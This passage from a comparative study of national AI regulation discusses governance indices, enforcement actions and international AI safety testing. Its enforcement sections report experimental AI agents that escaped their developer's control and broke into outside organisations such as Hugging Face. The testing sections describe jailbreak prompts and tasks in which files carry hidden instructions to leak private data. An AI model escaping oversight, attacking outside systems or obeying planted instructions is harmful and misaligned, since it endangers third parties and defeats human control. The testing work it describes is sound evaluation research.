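None of these is an index of AI safety. In the Global Index, safety and security is one of 17 policy topics and counts for 3% of a country's score before penalties, the same as the share of the country's electricity that comes from low-carbon sources. Both weights follow from the scoring scheme in *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026). Five subject areas count equally. Within each area, AI policy counts for 60%, the work of civil society organisations for 10%, and wider conditions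 such as the rule of law for 30%. Four policy topics share the 60% in the area that includes safety, and two indicators share the 30% in the area that includes electricity.

A country can earn up to 22 points on each policy topic, with up to 16 for official texts and up to 6 for government initiatives. Up to 12 of the points for texts depend on the type of document. A guideline earns 7 of these and a draft earns 1. Up to three initiatives count, and each earns 2 points, whether it is a training course or an independent oversight body.

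This scoring helps explain why the United Kingdom, which has no general AI statute, gets 71 out of 100 for AI policy, while South Korea, which adopted one before the index stopped collecting evidence, gets 42. Even a strong statute earns no points on topics it doesn't mention, and the British government has probably published texts and started projects on more of the 17 topics, which include gender equality, environmental impact and procurement.

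### Why Singapore ranks 7th and 40th

Of the report's seven countries, only the United Kingdom ranks in the top ten in both of the larger indices. The EU has no rank of its own in either. The last column of the table gives the number of AI laws that Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts for G20 members.

| Country | AI readiness, of 195 | Responsible AI, of 135 | Responsible AI rank under other methods | AI laws passed, 2016–2025 |
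|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 27 | 21–33 | 25 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 7 | 6–11 | 6 |
| South Korea | 5 | 37 | 37–44 | 17 |
| Singapore | 7 | 40 | 38–51 | Not in the G20 |
| China | 8 | 42 | 40–72 | 1 |
| Japan | 14 | 24 | 15–24 | 10 |
| India | 27 | 46 | 37–55 | 1 |

Singapore ranks 33 places lower in one index than in the other, even though that index covers fewer countries. The clearest reason is that the two indexes assess AI in government differently. Iida and colleagues give Singapore 92.5 out of 100 for public sector adoption, which covers testing AI on government problems, expanding what works and delivering services online. Adams and colleagues give it 29 for AI in public service, which depends mostly on whether the government trains its officials, has rules for buying AI, discloses the algorithms it uses and lets civil society take part in policy. A government can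 therefore score well on the first measure while disclosing little about how it uses AI.

The Global Index gives Singapore 37 for AI policy and 3 for civil society, but 76 for wider conditions. Singapore's overall score is 30 points below Norway's, and AI policy accounts for almost 21 of those points. Singapore's reliance on voluntary guidance probably explains much of the policy gap, since the index gives fewer points for guidelines than for statutes.

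China's ranks, 8th and 42nd, are a similar distance apart, but for different reasons. China scores 51 on AI policy, higher than Singapore, but only 49 on wider conditions, which include measures of democracy and the rule of law. It also loses a tenth of its score because researchers documented four government uses of AI that they considered an unacceptable risk to rights. This category includes biometric surveillance and social scoring. Without that penalty, and with every other score unchanged, China would rank about 35th.

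The index lowers a country's score by at most a tenth, however serious the abuse. Adams and colleagues admit that a country engaged in serious violations may still score relatively well. The penalty also depends on someone documenting the abuse, which is harder where journalists and campaigners can't work freely.

### Counting laws

A count of laws gives every law the same weight, although it looks more objective than a score because it seems to require no weights. The American Take It Down Act, which deals with intimate images, counts as much as South Korea's AI Basic Act. Stanford HAI warns that one major law can matter more than dozens of narrow ones, and that a large bill with several AI provisions still counts once.

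The United States leads the G20 with 25 AI-related laws, although it has no comprehensive federal AI statute. China has only one law in the count, even though its regulators can keep a chatbot off the market. China's total is probably low because the count covers only bills passed into law, and Chinese ministries write most of the country's AI rules. The count also excludes state laws. California alone passed 62 AI-related bills between 2016 and 2025.

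EU law also creates a risk of counting one law several times. In the Global Index, binding EU laws can count for each member state on up to ten policy topics. Between its first and second editions, the index recorded 76 gains in binding coverage worldwide. The AI Act produced 51 of them, across 21 countries.

### How weights can reverse a ranking

Suppose an evaluator scores two invented countries, A and B, on the five categories of the framework described earlier.

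| Category | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance and safety | 4 | 3 |
| Effectiveness and feasibility | 3 | 4 |
| Comprehensiveness and scope | 4 | 3 |
| User rights | 5 | 2 |
| Socioeconomic impact and innovation | 2 | 5 |
| Overall, with equal weights | 3.6 | 3.4 |
| Overall, with 40% on the last category and 15% on each other | 3.2 | 3.8 |

With equal weights, A leads by 0.2 points. If the evaluator cares more about economic benefits and gives the last category a weight of 40%, B leads by 0.6 points. The order changes once that category's weight passes 25%, only five percentage points above the default, even though neither country has changed its policies.

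Real rankings can reverse in the same way. Ethiopia ranks four places above South Africa in the Global Index, with a score of 31.3 against 29.7. Ethiopia has the stronger AI policy score (34 against 11), but South Africa scores far higher on civil society (44 against 1) and wider conditions (63 against 37). If the three parts counted equally, South Africa would score 39.1 and Ethiopia 23.8.

Adeleke and colleagues give government policy 60% of the weight because they think it has the most direct influence on how AI is governed and their evidence on civil society is less reliable. Both are sensible reasons to give policy the largest share, but they would also fit a weight of 50%.

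The index's developers had it independently tested under 47 combinations of methods. Norway came first in every ranking used to calculate the published ranges of ranks, but about a third of countries moved more than ten places even among the simpler methods. The published ranges leave out each country's most extreme results and the methods that changed the ranking most, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

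### Estimated and borrowed figures

Fifteen of the 38 indicators in the Global Index come from other organisations, such as the World Bank. Where a figure is missing, Adeleke and colleagues usually fill it with the average for countries in the same region and income group. This matters little for most countries, because about 96% of the figures exist. But Palestine lacked eight of the fifteen, so its rank partly reflects other countries' data. That rank shifted by at least ten places when the auditors changed how they handled the gaps.

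Some scores combine whole indices. In an appendix to their mapping, Schwab and colleagues calculate a score for democracy and AI governance from sources including the AI and Democratic Values Index, the Oxford Insights ranking and an IMF index of preparedness for AI. Any mistake or bias in those indices can pass into the new score.

The same score includes a scale for general AI legislation, from 10 for a fully enforced law to 0 for none. The scale reflects a view about the best way to regulate, since it gives no credit for Singapore's mix of sector laws and voluntary guidance.

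### What indices do well

The best argument for indices is that they cover many countries. More than 160 people worked on the data for the Global Index, including researchers in each country who read official texts in the original languages. Their work brings in countries that most comparisons ignore. The Kyrgyz Republic, for example, ranks 31st, ahead of South Korea. Its 2025 Digital Code lets people object to automated decisions and appeal to a regulator or a court. A lawyer looking for provisions to borrow might miss this code by studying only the largest economies.

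Indices also put pressure on governments. According to Iida and colleagues, national governments, UNESCO and the G20 use the readiness index as a benchmark, and the team invites governments to submit evidence for the next edition. A poor result may help a minister get money for a regulator. But governments can also raise a score with little effort. In the Global Index, it is much easier to earn two points by running a workshop than by setting up an oversight body. Adams and colleagues found that 70 countries had used training courses or workshops to carry out their AI policies, while only 28 had set up independent oversight bodies. The index's scoring does little to discourage that difference, though it did not necessarily cause it.

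A third use is tracking change. Between the two editions of the Global Index, the average number of policy topics covered by an official text rose from 2.5 to 4.7 in developing countries and from 8.2 to 11.1 in developed countries. Most of the coverage in developing countries is still non-binding. These figures are comparable because they include only the kinds of evidence that both editions collected. The researchers advise against comparing total scores because the method changed.

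### How to read an index

1. Find out what the index is trying to measure before looking at the ranks. A company choosing where to sell AI to governments might learn a lot from the readiness index. Someone worried about loss of control over frontier models would learn very little from it.
2. Use the most detailed score that fits the question. For AI policy alone, China's 51 and Singapore's 37 are more useful than their overall ranks, which are almost the same.
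3. Treat countries as roughly tied if their ranges overlap. If an index publishes no ranges, recalculate the result with a few other reasonable weights.
4. Check the cutoff date and the version. The Global Index stopped collecting evidence on 30 September 2025, so its 2026 edition misses the EU's postponement of its high-risk duties. Oxford Insights published incorrect scores and ranks in December 2025 and replaced them the next month.
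5. Before treating a higher rank as progress, check whether the method changed. China rose from 23rd to 8th in the readiness index in the same edition that Oxford Insights changed the index's central question and adopted a new framework. Some of that rise may have had nothing to do with anything China did that year.

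## Checking the comparison against practice and explaining the differences

A country can score highly on an index for a law that nobody applies. *Exploring known unknowns in the AI regulatory landscape*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that the main databases count laws and strategies but don't measure whether those policies achieve their goals. Anyone who has coded the texts therefore also needs records of what officials, courts and companies did afterwards.

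| Evidence | What to record | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement actions | The law used, the conduct and the result | Few cases can mean good compliance or an idle regulator |
| Staff and budgets | People who work on AI, and how many companies they supervise | Some of the money may go to promoting AI |
| Court cases | Claims, rulings and settlements | A settlement leaves no ruling for later cases |
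| Compliance records | Filings, audits and answers to officials | Companies write most of them |

The number of cases also needs a denominator, such as the number of complaints. Ten fines from 20 complaints suggest a much more active regulator than ten fines from 2,000. The results belong in a separate column beside the coding of the text, because a binding duty that no official enforces is different from no duty. A new government or a larger budget could lead officials to enforce it without any change in the law.

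### What regulators enforce

Hilliard, Gulley and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence policy worldwide*, surveyed the uses that AI laws target, the laws' main requirements and how governments enforce them. They covered the EU, the United Kingdom, China, Brazil, Russia and the United States, which had introduced the most AI laws. They added South Korea for its comprehensive statute and Singapore for its flexible approach.

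Many of the horizontal laws put the heaviest duties on the riskiest systems, but they differ on which systems those are. Sectoral laws mostly target recruitment and other personnel software, self-driving vehicles and generative AI. Enforcement typically concerns data protection, intellectual property, discrimination and deceptive practices. Laws on all four subjects long predate chatbots, so much of the available evidence is about older laws and reveals little about whether the new AI statutes work.

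A tracker kept by the newsletter techieray has a similar balance, with more than 1,825 entries on privacy, data protection and cybersecurity, from 133 jurisdictions, compared with roughly 240 on copyright. The entries record regulatory activity in general, so they can't be used to count fines.

The Grok scandal is a useful check on the comparison because several regulators responded to the same product. California opened an investigation on 14 January 2026 into sexual images that people had made with xAI's model (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Launches Investigation into xAI, Grok*, 2026). The European Commission and two British regulators, Ofcom and the Information Commissioner's Office, also investigated, according to the business group EACCNY. The Commission used the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest online platforms to assess each year whether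 their services spread illegal content. The law firm Taylor Wessing expected the Commission to ask whether X had considered this misuse of Grok beforehand. A comparison limited to AI statutes would have missed the European and British cases.

Penalties under older laws can also be similar in places with very different reputations. *The High Cost of Non-Compliance*, a list by the compliance company Holistic AI, reports that the American iTutor Group paid the equivalent of €336,000 over automated age discrimination, and that a Berlin bank paid €300,000 for failing to explain an automated decision. But two cases are too few to show a pattern, and most of the penalties Holistic AI had found by then were in the EU.

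### The AI Office's first four months

The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained enforcement powers over general-purpose models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions. The Office also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build on other firms' models.

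The Commission confirmed the requests on 1 September and said it had sent them to more than 30 providers. TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) describes one track on the safety of the most advanced models and another on copyright and transparency. The second is aimed especially at companies that had skipped voluntary talks or had not published a summary of their training data.

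The Commission then toughened its language. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier told AI companies to "get their house in order" and said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). In October Commissioner Henna Virkkunen disclosed information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had broken into outside organisations. The AI Office had decided that the documents the two companies volunteered were insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

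Legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents, partly because OpenAI's agents ran on experimental models inside a research environment. The Act mainly regulates models that a company has placed on the EU market.

Staffing is another reason for caution. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people in July, about one for each company that received a request (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). National authorities were further behind. By March, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which authority would be their single point of contact, though the deadline was August 2025 (高雅, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The same article reports that Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, objected that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post.

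A request for information is the mildest of the Office's powers. The EU's enforcement is therefore still much weaker than what its law allows, but four months is too short a time to call that a failure.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California's SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face break-in, as Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI anyway on 16 November 2026, under the state's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance.

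According to the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, hundreds of agents took part in an attack that lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI says it found out only when Hugging Face told it. In its deception claim, the complaint alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it kept strict control over its tests, but removed safeguards from experimental models and missed signs that its agents had escaped. The nuisance claim treats such testing as a danger to the public. Neither claim depends on a compute threshold or on SB 53's definition of an incident.

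California wants a court to order changes and make OpenAI give up its profits from the practices, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). The state also seeks up to $2,500 per violation from each defendant, so the total depends on what a judge counts as a violation. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026). If 80 incidents each counted as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. If a judge instead counted one violation for each of a million misled users, each defendant could owe $2.5 billion.

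OpenAI replies that every major laboratory has the same problem and that it has published technical and independent reports, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. The state's allegations are unproven, and a judge may also doubt that a nuisance law is suited to software testing. A settlement would leave that question open.

The suit also shows how a narrow reporting duty hampers a regulator. California complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. With a broader duty, officials could have had an incident report within days instead of having to fight over documents months later.

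Florida had already sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June, over harm to ChatGPT users. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists claims including deceptive practices, negligence and public nuisance, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. Florida's attorney general is a Republican and California's is a Democrat, but both used laws against deception and nuisance.

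### Where the written rules mislead

American export law is another older law with more force than a reader of AI statutes would expect. A newsletter entry from techieray (2026) describes how Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued over a federal directive that cut off all foreign nationals from the models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company argued that the directive exceeded the government's powers under export and emergency laws. The US government had no general AI statute to rely on, but it still stopped a developer from offering these models to most of the world.

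In China, how strictly AI is governed can depend on the harm. According to techieray, the country's internet regulator has acted over the transparency and fairness of algorithms. The University of Turku's account mentions action against counterfeit AI services, which also protected domestic companies such as DeepSeek from imitators. But a Chinese court ruled that a provider was not responsible for its AI's hallucinations (false statements presented as fact). Chinese law may therefore help a user misled by a chatbot less than its demanding rules on filing and content suggest.

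Chinese regulators often enforce through campaigns, in which officials concentrate on one problem for a few months. The number of accounts or products removed in a campaign shows how hard officials worked, but not what share of violations they found or whether the problem returned afterward. A researcher should therefore look for later actions against the same conduct.

### Testing the explanations

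The University of Turku's account attributes the differences between the EU, the United States and China to values, the structure of their technology industries and their institutions. These explanations sound plausible, partly because each seems to fit after the fact. Eight jurisdictions are too few for a serious statistical test, but simple comparisons can still weaken an explanation. If a policy changes while its supposed cause stays the same, or if two governments share the cause but choose different policies, something else must have contributed.

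Public values explain the first comparison poorly, because American federal policy reversed within days in January 2025 while American culture did not. In *How countries write their AI futures*, Spill describes a similar difference between American policy documents. Spill groups national strategies by content and puts the 2025 American Action Plan in a growth-oriented cluster, but says the White House's legislative recommendations of March 2026 would belong elsewhere.

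Governments have also done little to find out what the public wants. *Missing Persons*, a study of 68 countries and the EU, found that 43 had an AI strategy by October 2022. Eighteen had tried to involve citizens, 13 had openly invited comments, and only four could show that the comments helped shape the final text. Values can still influence policy through elections or by ruling out options that voters would never accept.

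Asking people in every country the same survey question could test this more directly. Hardly anyone would say that AI should be unsafe, so a useful question would involve a choice, for example between getting new AI tools sooner and having officials test them first. With random samples of 1,000 people per country, a difference between two countries of less than about four percentage points could easily be due to chance. Even a close match between opinion and law would not prove that opinion came first, because people may grow to like the rules they live under.

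Legal tradition matches the presence of a general AI statute better than one might expect. The EU, Japan and South Korea, whose law rests mostly on written codes, have such statutes. The United States, the United Kingdom, Singapore and India have common-law systems, where judges' past decisions carry more weight, and they have no general AI statute at the national level. But tradition explains the form of the rules much better than their strictness. Japan's statute has no fines, while South Korea's does. Common law also doesn't prevent AI statutes, since some American states have passed them.

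Form of government explains less than the contrast between democracies and one-party states suggests. California enacted a law on AI companions in October 2025, which Stanford HAI lists among the year's main policy events. Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026) reports that China's regulator had published draft rules on the same subject by early January. Both governments had noticed that people can become attached to chatbots. The political system explains more of the rest of the Chinese draft, including its bans on subversive content. Federalism also matters, because it allows California to regulate frontier developers while the federal government tries to stop the state.

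If governments want to protect their own frontier developers, those that have them should be more lenient. The US federal government fits this prediction, but China makes its own developers pass content tests before launching a chatbot. California fits even worse, because it hosts most of the leading American laboratories and regulates them more heavily than most other states. The industry's size and lobbying can still affect the details, and California's governor vetoed the stricter SB 1047. A home industry also affects what a government can enforce. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, can sue OpenAI in San Francisco, which officials in Seoul can't do.

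Rivalry between states helps explain why the United States combines freedom at home with export controls. It can't explain why the United States and China, which are in the same rivalry, treat new chatbots in opposite ways.

Incidents best explain when governments act. After the July break-in, the EU questioned OpenAI, Washington obtained a voluntary accord and California sued. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill on 24 September that would create a permanent AI Safety Board and allow fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day. In Australia, an agent's breach of a Medicare portal also prompted calls for new rules.

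But it is easy to overstate an incident's influence. Legislators had set the August start date for the AI Office's powers two years earlier, so the break-in may have influenced what the Office asked but not when it could start asking. Governments also responded very differently to the same event, mostly because each used the powers it already had. The most convincing explanation is therefore that incidents draw attention to a problem, existing laws and institutions limit the possible responses, and the people in office choose among them. Their role in that choice is why a change of president mattered so much in 2025.

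### Converging or drifting apart

Dickens, a specialist quoted in the International Bar Association's *Setting the standards for AI*, sees "very substantial inconsistencies" between new AI laws but also some shared principles. BISI's *Global Fragmentation of AI Governance and Regulation* predicts that the laws will diverge further through 2027, as enforcement widens the gap between the EU and the United States. Evidence can support both views, because Dickens is describing the new laws and BISI is predicting how they will change.

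| Measure | Direction | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects of the rules | Converging | Labelling, AI companions and frontier safety appear in very different systems |
| General method | Converging | Many laws put heavier duties on greater risks |
| Which systems count as high-risk | Still far apart | Hilliard and colleagues found inconsistent lists |
| Laws used in enforcement | Similar | Privacy, discrimination and deception laws do much of the work |
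| Legal force | Still far apart | Some governments impose fines where others offer advice |
| Duties on frontier developers | Mixed | New York moved closer to California; Washington moved away from Brussels |

Similar wording is the weakest evidence of convergence, since Schwab and colleagues found that governments address the same subjects with very different legal force. Three of the measures also describe a difference at only one date, so they can't show whether that difference is growing. To establish a trend, a researcher would have to code the same jurisdictions in the same way at two dates.

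Counts of binding laws need just as much care. BISI says that more than 70 countries have AI strategies but only around 27 have binding laws on AI. The EU's 27 member states alone would account for that second figure, without South Korea. If BISI counted the EU as one, the figure would have to include many more countries outside it. A reader can't tell how rare binding laws are without knowing how BISI counted the EU.

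Sub-Saharan Africa and North America both average about 1.5 data localisation measures per country. These measures restrict where companies may store or send data. Stanford HAI reports 77 of them in East Asia and the Pacific by 2024, 71 in sub-Saharan Africa and only three in North America, and concludes that North America takes a different approach. But the totals for sub-Saharan Africa and North America differ mainly because the first region has nearly 50 countries and the second has two large ones.

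For companies, the most useful measure is what each government requires of the same product. On that measure, US federal policy and EU law on frontier models do differ, and the gap grew after January 2025. For other systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, the EU temporarily narrowed the gap by postponing its high-risk duties. BISI's forecast therefore depends heavily on whether the AI Office moves from asking American developers questions to ordering changes or imposing fines.

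## Making terms, requirements and test results comparable

Governments can make their rules easier to compare without changing any law. Their officials and experts can agree on definitions, match one framework's requirements to another's, and run the same tests on the same AI models.

### Agreed words, different laws

The *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence* is a list of AI terms that the EU and the United States define in the same way. It came from the EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council, which was a forum for ministers and officials from both sides. In the first edition, published in 2023, the council argued that common terms mattered more as each side wrote its own AI policies.

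The experts defined 65 terms and set aside others that had no fixed definition in laws or official documents. They then invited comments, received 34 contributions and gave most attention to proposals that cited authoritative sources. Nextgov's *US, EU update shared AI taxonomy, unveil new research alliance* (2024) dates the second edition to April 2024. That edition amended 24 definitions and added 13. Another 24 terms had received no comments, which the experts took as "evidence of an emerging consensus". With so few contributions, however, the lack of comments may only mean that people didn't have time to respond.

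The entry for "deep fake" shows that jurisdictions can share a definition and still have different rules. It follows the wording of the EU's AI Act and covers AI-made images, sound or video that a person would wrongly take to be authentic. A fake video of a politician giving a speech fits this definition in both the EU and the United States. In the EU, whoever uses AI to make the video generally has to disclose that it is artificial. No general federal law in the United States requires this. The federal Take It Down Act uses a different term, "digital forgery", and covers only intimate images.

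Some definitions refer to national law. The entry for "trustworthy AI" combines a European formula (lawful, ethical and robust) with a list of qualities from the US standards agency NIST. Its first condition is "compliance with all applicable laws and regulations", so the same recruitment software could meet the definition in Texas but not in Germany.

The law behind a definition can also change. The list's entry on discrimination includes AI systems that treat groups unequally because of technical limitations. A year after the second edition, President Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to cases about practices that appear neutral but disadvantage one group.

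Experts comparing Chinese and English terms first have to agree on translations, since *anquan* can mean safety or security. Specialists from Tsinghua University and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, have worked on a glossary in an unofficial dialogue. Such a glossary needs to explain each term's effect as well as translate it. For example, *bei'an* (备案) is usually translated as "filing", which sounds like sending in a form, but for a public chatbot the process is close to licensing.

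International standards bodies also publish a vocabulary, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022). European standards organisations adopted it unchanged, and the national standards bodies of 34 countries, including the United Kingdom and Türkiye, have to implement it. But a court would apply the AI Act's own definition of an AI system.

### Matching requirements row by row

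A crosswalk is a table that matches the requirements of one framework to those of another, item by item. According to the Center for Data Innovation, the EU and the United States planned to map terms across NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, the AI Act and a Biden-era document on AI and civil rights. That plan led to the shared list of terms.

NIST went further with Singapore and Japan. In October 2023, NIST and Singapore published a crosswalk between NIST's framework and AI Verify, Singapore's testing system. Two crosswalks with Japan's AI Guidelines for Business followed in 2024, the first on terminology and the second on content.

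NIST's framework lists 72 short outcomes under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. To make a crosswalk, experts look for passages in the other framework that describe the same outcome, for each of the 72. The rows below show a simplified version of this process. Their ratings are illustrative and don't come from the official crosswalks.

| NIST's framework | The other framework | Match |
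|---|---|---|
| Define, assess and document how people oversee the system | Singapore: checks on human agency and oversight | Full. Much of the same paperwork can serve both |
| Evaluate fairness and bias, and document the results | Singapore: statistical fairness tests and checks on procedures | Partial. NIST also counts biases in how people and institutions use a system, which a statistical test can miss |
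| Nothing comparable among its seven characteristics of trustworthy AI | Japan: ensuring fair competition | Missing |

A partial match can be more useful in one direction than in the other. A company that has run Singapore's fairness tests already has some of the evidence that NIST recommends, but one that has followed NIST's advice may have chosen different tests and would then still have to run Singapore's.

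All three frameworks are voluntary, so even a full match has no legal effect. A crosswalk between binding laws would matter more to a company but would have more gaps. Schwab and colleagues cite a finding that two central terms in California's SB 53, "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident", have no direct counterpart in EU law. If a table listed only the matches, a company could not tell from it what work remains.

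### A common standard and a common questionnaire

Eight governments would need 28 crosswalks to match every framework to every other one, but only eight if each matched its own framework to one international standard. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the obvious candidate. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal audits an organisation uses to control its AI work. Independent certifiers can check whether a company meets these requirements.

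The shortcut can mislead when frameworks only partly match the standard. If Japan's framework shares some requirements with the standard and Singapore's shares different ones, the two frameworks may have little in common. The certificate also covers the organisation's procedures and does not show that any particular model is safe. The standard requires a company to assess how its AI affects people, but largely lets the company decide how much risk to accept. European standards bodies have been writing a separate standard for the quality management duties in the AI Act.

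The G7's Hiroshima code of conduct, from October 2023, lists 11 voluntary actions for developers of advanced AI, such as testing models before release and reporting on their limits. In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, launched a seven-part questionnaire on how companies carry out these actions. The OECD publishes the answers but does not verify them.

Participation has been modest. The OECD's first analysis, in September 2025, covered 20 organisations, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several large Japanese companies. Readers can compare answers to the same question, which is much easier than searching 20 differently organised safety reports. But two companies can both truthfully report that outsiders tested their models, even if one gave the testers three days and the other three months.

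### One model, three scores

Some governments run tests together as well as comparing documents. The international network of AI safety institutes has ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. By November 2026 it had published three joint exercises, all of which focused more on testing methods than on ranking models.

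| Exercise | Participants | Models | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | Led by the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | School mathematics, reading and questions in 14 languages |
| Languages, February 2025 | Nine members, without the United States | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Harmful requests in ten languages |
| Agents, July 2025 | Nine members, without the United States | Two models for fraud and data leaks, two for hacking | Simulated office tasks in nine languages, and hacking puzzles |

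The February exercise also had a cybersecurity strand.

*Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, describes a pilot in which the three lead institutes ran the same tests on the same model and got different scores. On a set of school mathematics problems, the American institute measured 96.4% and Singapore's 89.9%, though both had shown the model the same eight worked examples. When the institutes compared their code and logs, they found that they had set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning and extracted its final answer in different ways. After corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

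The second difference was harder to remove. On a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, the model scored 82.7 in the American test, 77.5 in Singapore's and 73.3 in the British one. The Americans had told the model to reason step by step and had spent extra time refining their instructions. Nobody had made a mistake, but the American score is closer to what the model can do with expert help, while the British score is closer to what it does with simple instructions. If a law had set a limit of 80, the model would have exceeded it only in the American test.

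### What translation changes

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the exercise on languages, which Singapore led. Members translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards). Singapore ran the tests, and each institute then judged the answers in its own languages.

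Human reviewers found an average of 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Both models were generally a little less safe in other languages than in English, and jailbreaking was the weakest area. But they did worse on privacy in English than in some other languages. Most results come from one run, and most languages had few reviewers, so a gap of two or three points between languages means little.

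The translations also created problems. Canada's institute found that machine translation into Cantonese repeatedly switched to Mandarin. One prompt, meant to test for copyright violations, concerned T.S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*. Eliot died in 1965, so the copyright had expired in Canada by 2016, but in Britain it lasts until the end of 2035. A model that reproduced the whole poem could therefore fail the test under British law and pass under Canadian law. In French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, the models tended to avoid blunt refusals, which speakers would find rude, so counting phrases such as "I can't help with that" would miss many refusals.

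A third model also judged the answers, and its ratings differed from the human reviewers' in 18.9% of Japanese cases and 15% of Telugu ones. It often missed harmful advice that followed a warning. For example, when a user asked about running a DNA test on a named man's hair, the tested model advised caution but then explained what such a test requires. The judge model accepted the answer, but the human reviewer thought it encouraged the user to go ahead.

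### Testing agents

*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports both strands of the third exercise, on AI agents. Singapore led the strand on fraud and data leaks, and the United Kingdom led the one on hacking. The United States did not take part, although the hacking strand used an American institute's version of one of the tests.

Each model attempted 156 tasks per language in the test for fraud and data leaks. Some tasks asked for something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. In others, the user's request was harmless, but a file or web page contained a hidden instruction to send private data to a stranger. The larger model passed 46% of the tasks on average and the smaller one 23%, well below the rates in the language exercise.

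These figures make the agents look more dangerous than they were. An agent also failed if it refused an innocent request and, on some tasks, if it couldn't use the tools. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the innocent tasks. Translation added more failures, for instance when someone translated a name in the task but not in the tool that had to look it up. A pass rate that combines harmful acts with ordinary errors is a poor basis for a safety rule, and the participants recommend separate rates for each type of task.

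The judge models did worse than in the language exercise. Depending on the language, one disagreed with people in 15% to 36% of cases and the other in 23% to 41%. Both were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

The EU's AI Office was one of three institutes that ran the hacking strand, according to the European Commission. The institutes varied one setting at a time. Neither rewording the agent's instructions nor removing one of its tools made a significant difference. Increasing the randomness of the output made one of the two models do worse and didn't affect the other. The choice of puzzle set mattered most, with both models doing far better on the easier of the two. The pilot had found that instructions mattered a great deal, so an institute can't assume that a setting that made no difference in one test will make none in the next.

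The institutes gave each model ten attempts at every puzzle. One model had mixed results on 57% of the easier puzzles, succeeding in some attempts and failing in others, and the other model had mixed results on 49%. An average success rate doesn't show this variation. A company that wants reliable software cares about how often an agent succeeds, but someone defending a hospital's network may care whether it succeeds even once.

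### Who runs the tests and who is outside

Membership of the network doesn't give every institute the same control. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines each member's role in the three exercises. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models and built the tools to analyse the results. Kenya's researchers judged answers in Kiswahili in the second exercise and wrote ten new fraud tasks for the third, but the published records never show them running a model. They never show Canada, a much richer country, running one either, so money alone doesn't explain the pattern. The records can't show whether either country wanted a larger role.

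Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one strand. This would also improve the results, because the people best able to notice a bad score in Kiswahili currently have little control over the scoring tools.

Of the eight jurisdictions, China and India are outside the network, so the third exercise tested Hindi and Telugu without an Indian institute. Germany belongs only through the EU, but its National Security Council decided in June 2026 to create a German institute. Wählisch (2026) notes in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* that the government has yet to settle many questions about what the institute will be able to do.

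### Guidance instead of new tests in 2026

In December 2025 members met in San Diego and changed the network's name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The British government's press release, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, presents the change as a renewed focus on the science of testing, with the United Kingdom as coordinator. The new name omits "safety", a word the American institute had dropped from its own name six months earlier. NIST (2026) said in February that the American institute would use the network's discussions to "advocate for U.S. interests" as well as for good measurement.

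Adan and colleagues found no published joint exercise after July 2025. The network produced guidance instead. In February the British institute, UK AISI, published a list of points of agreement. Members agreed that evaluators should state a test's purpose in advance, explain their methods well enough for others to repeat them, report uncertainty and consider different languages.

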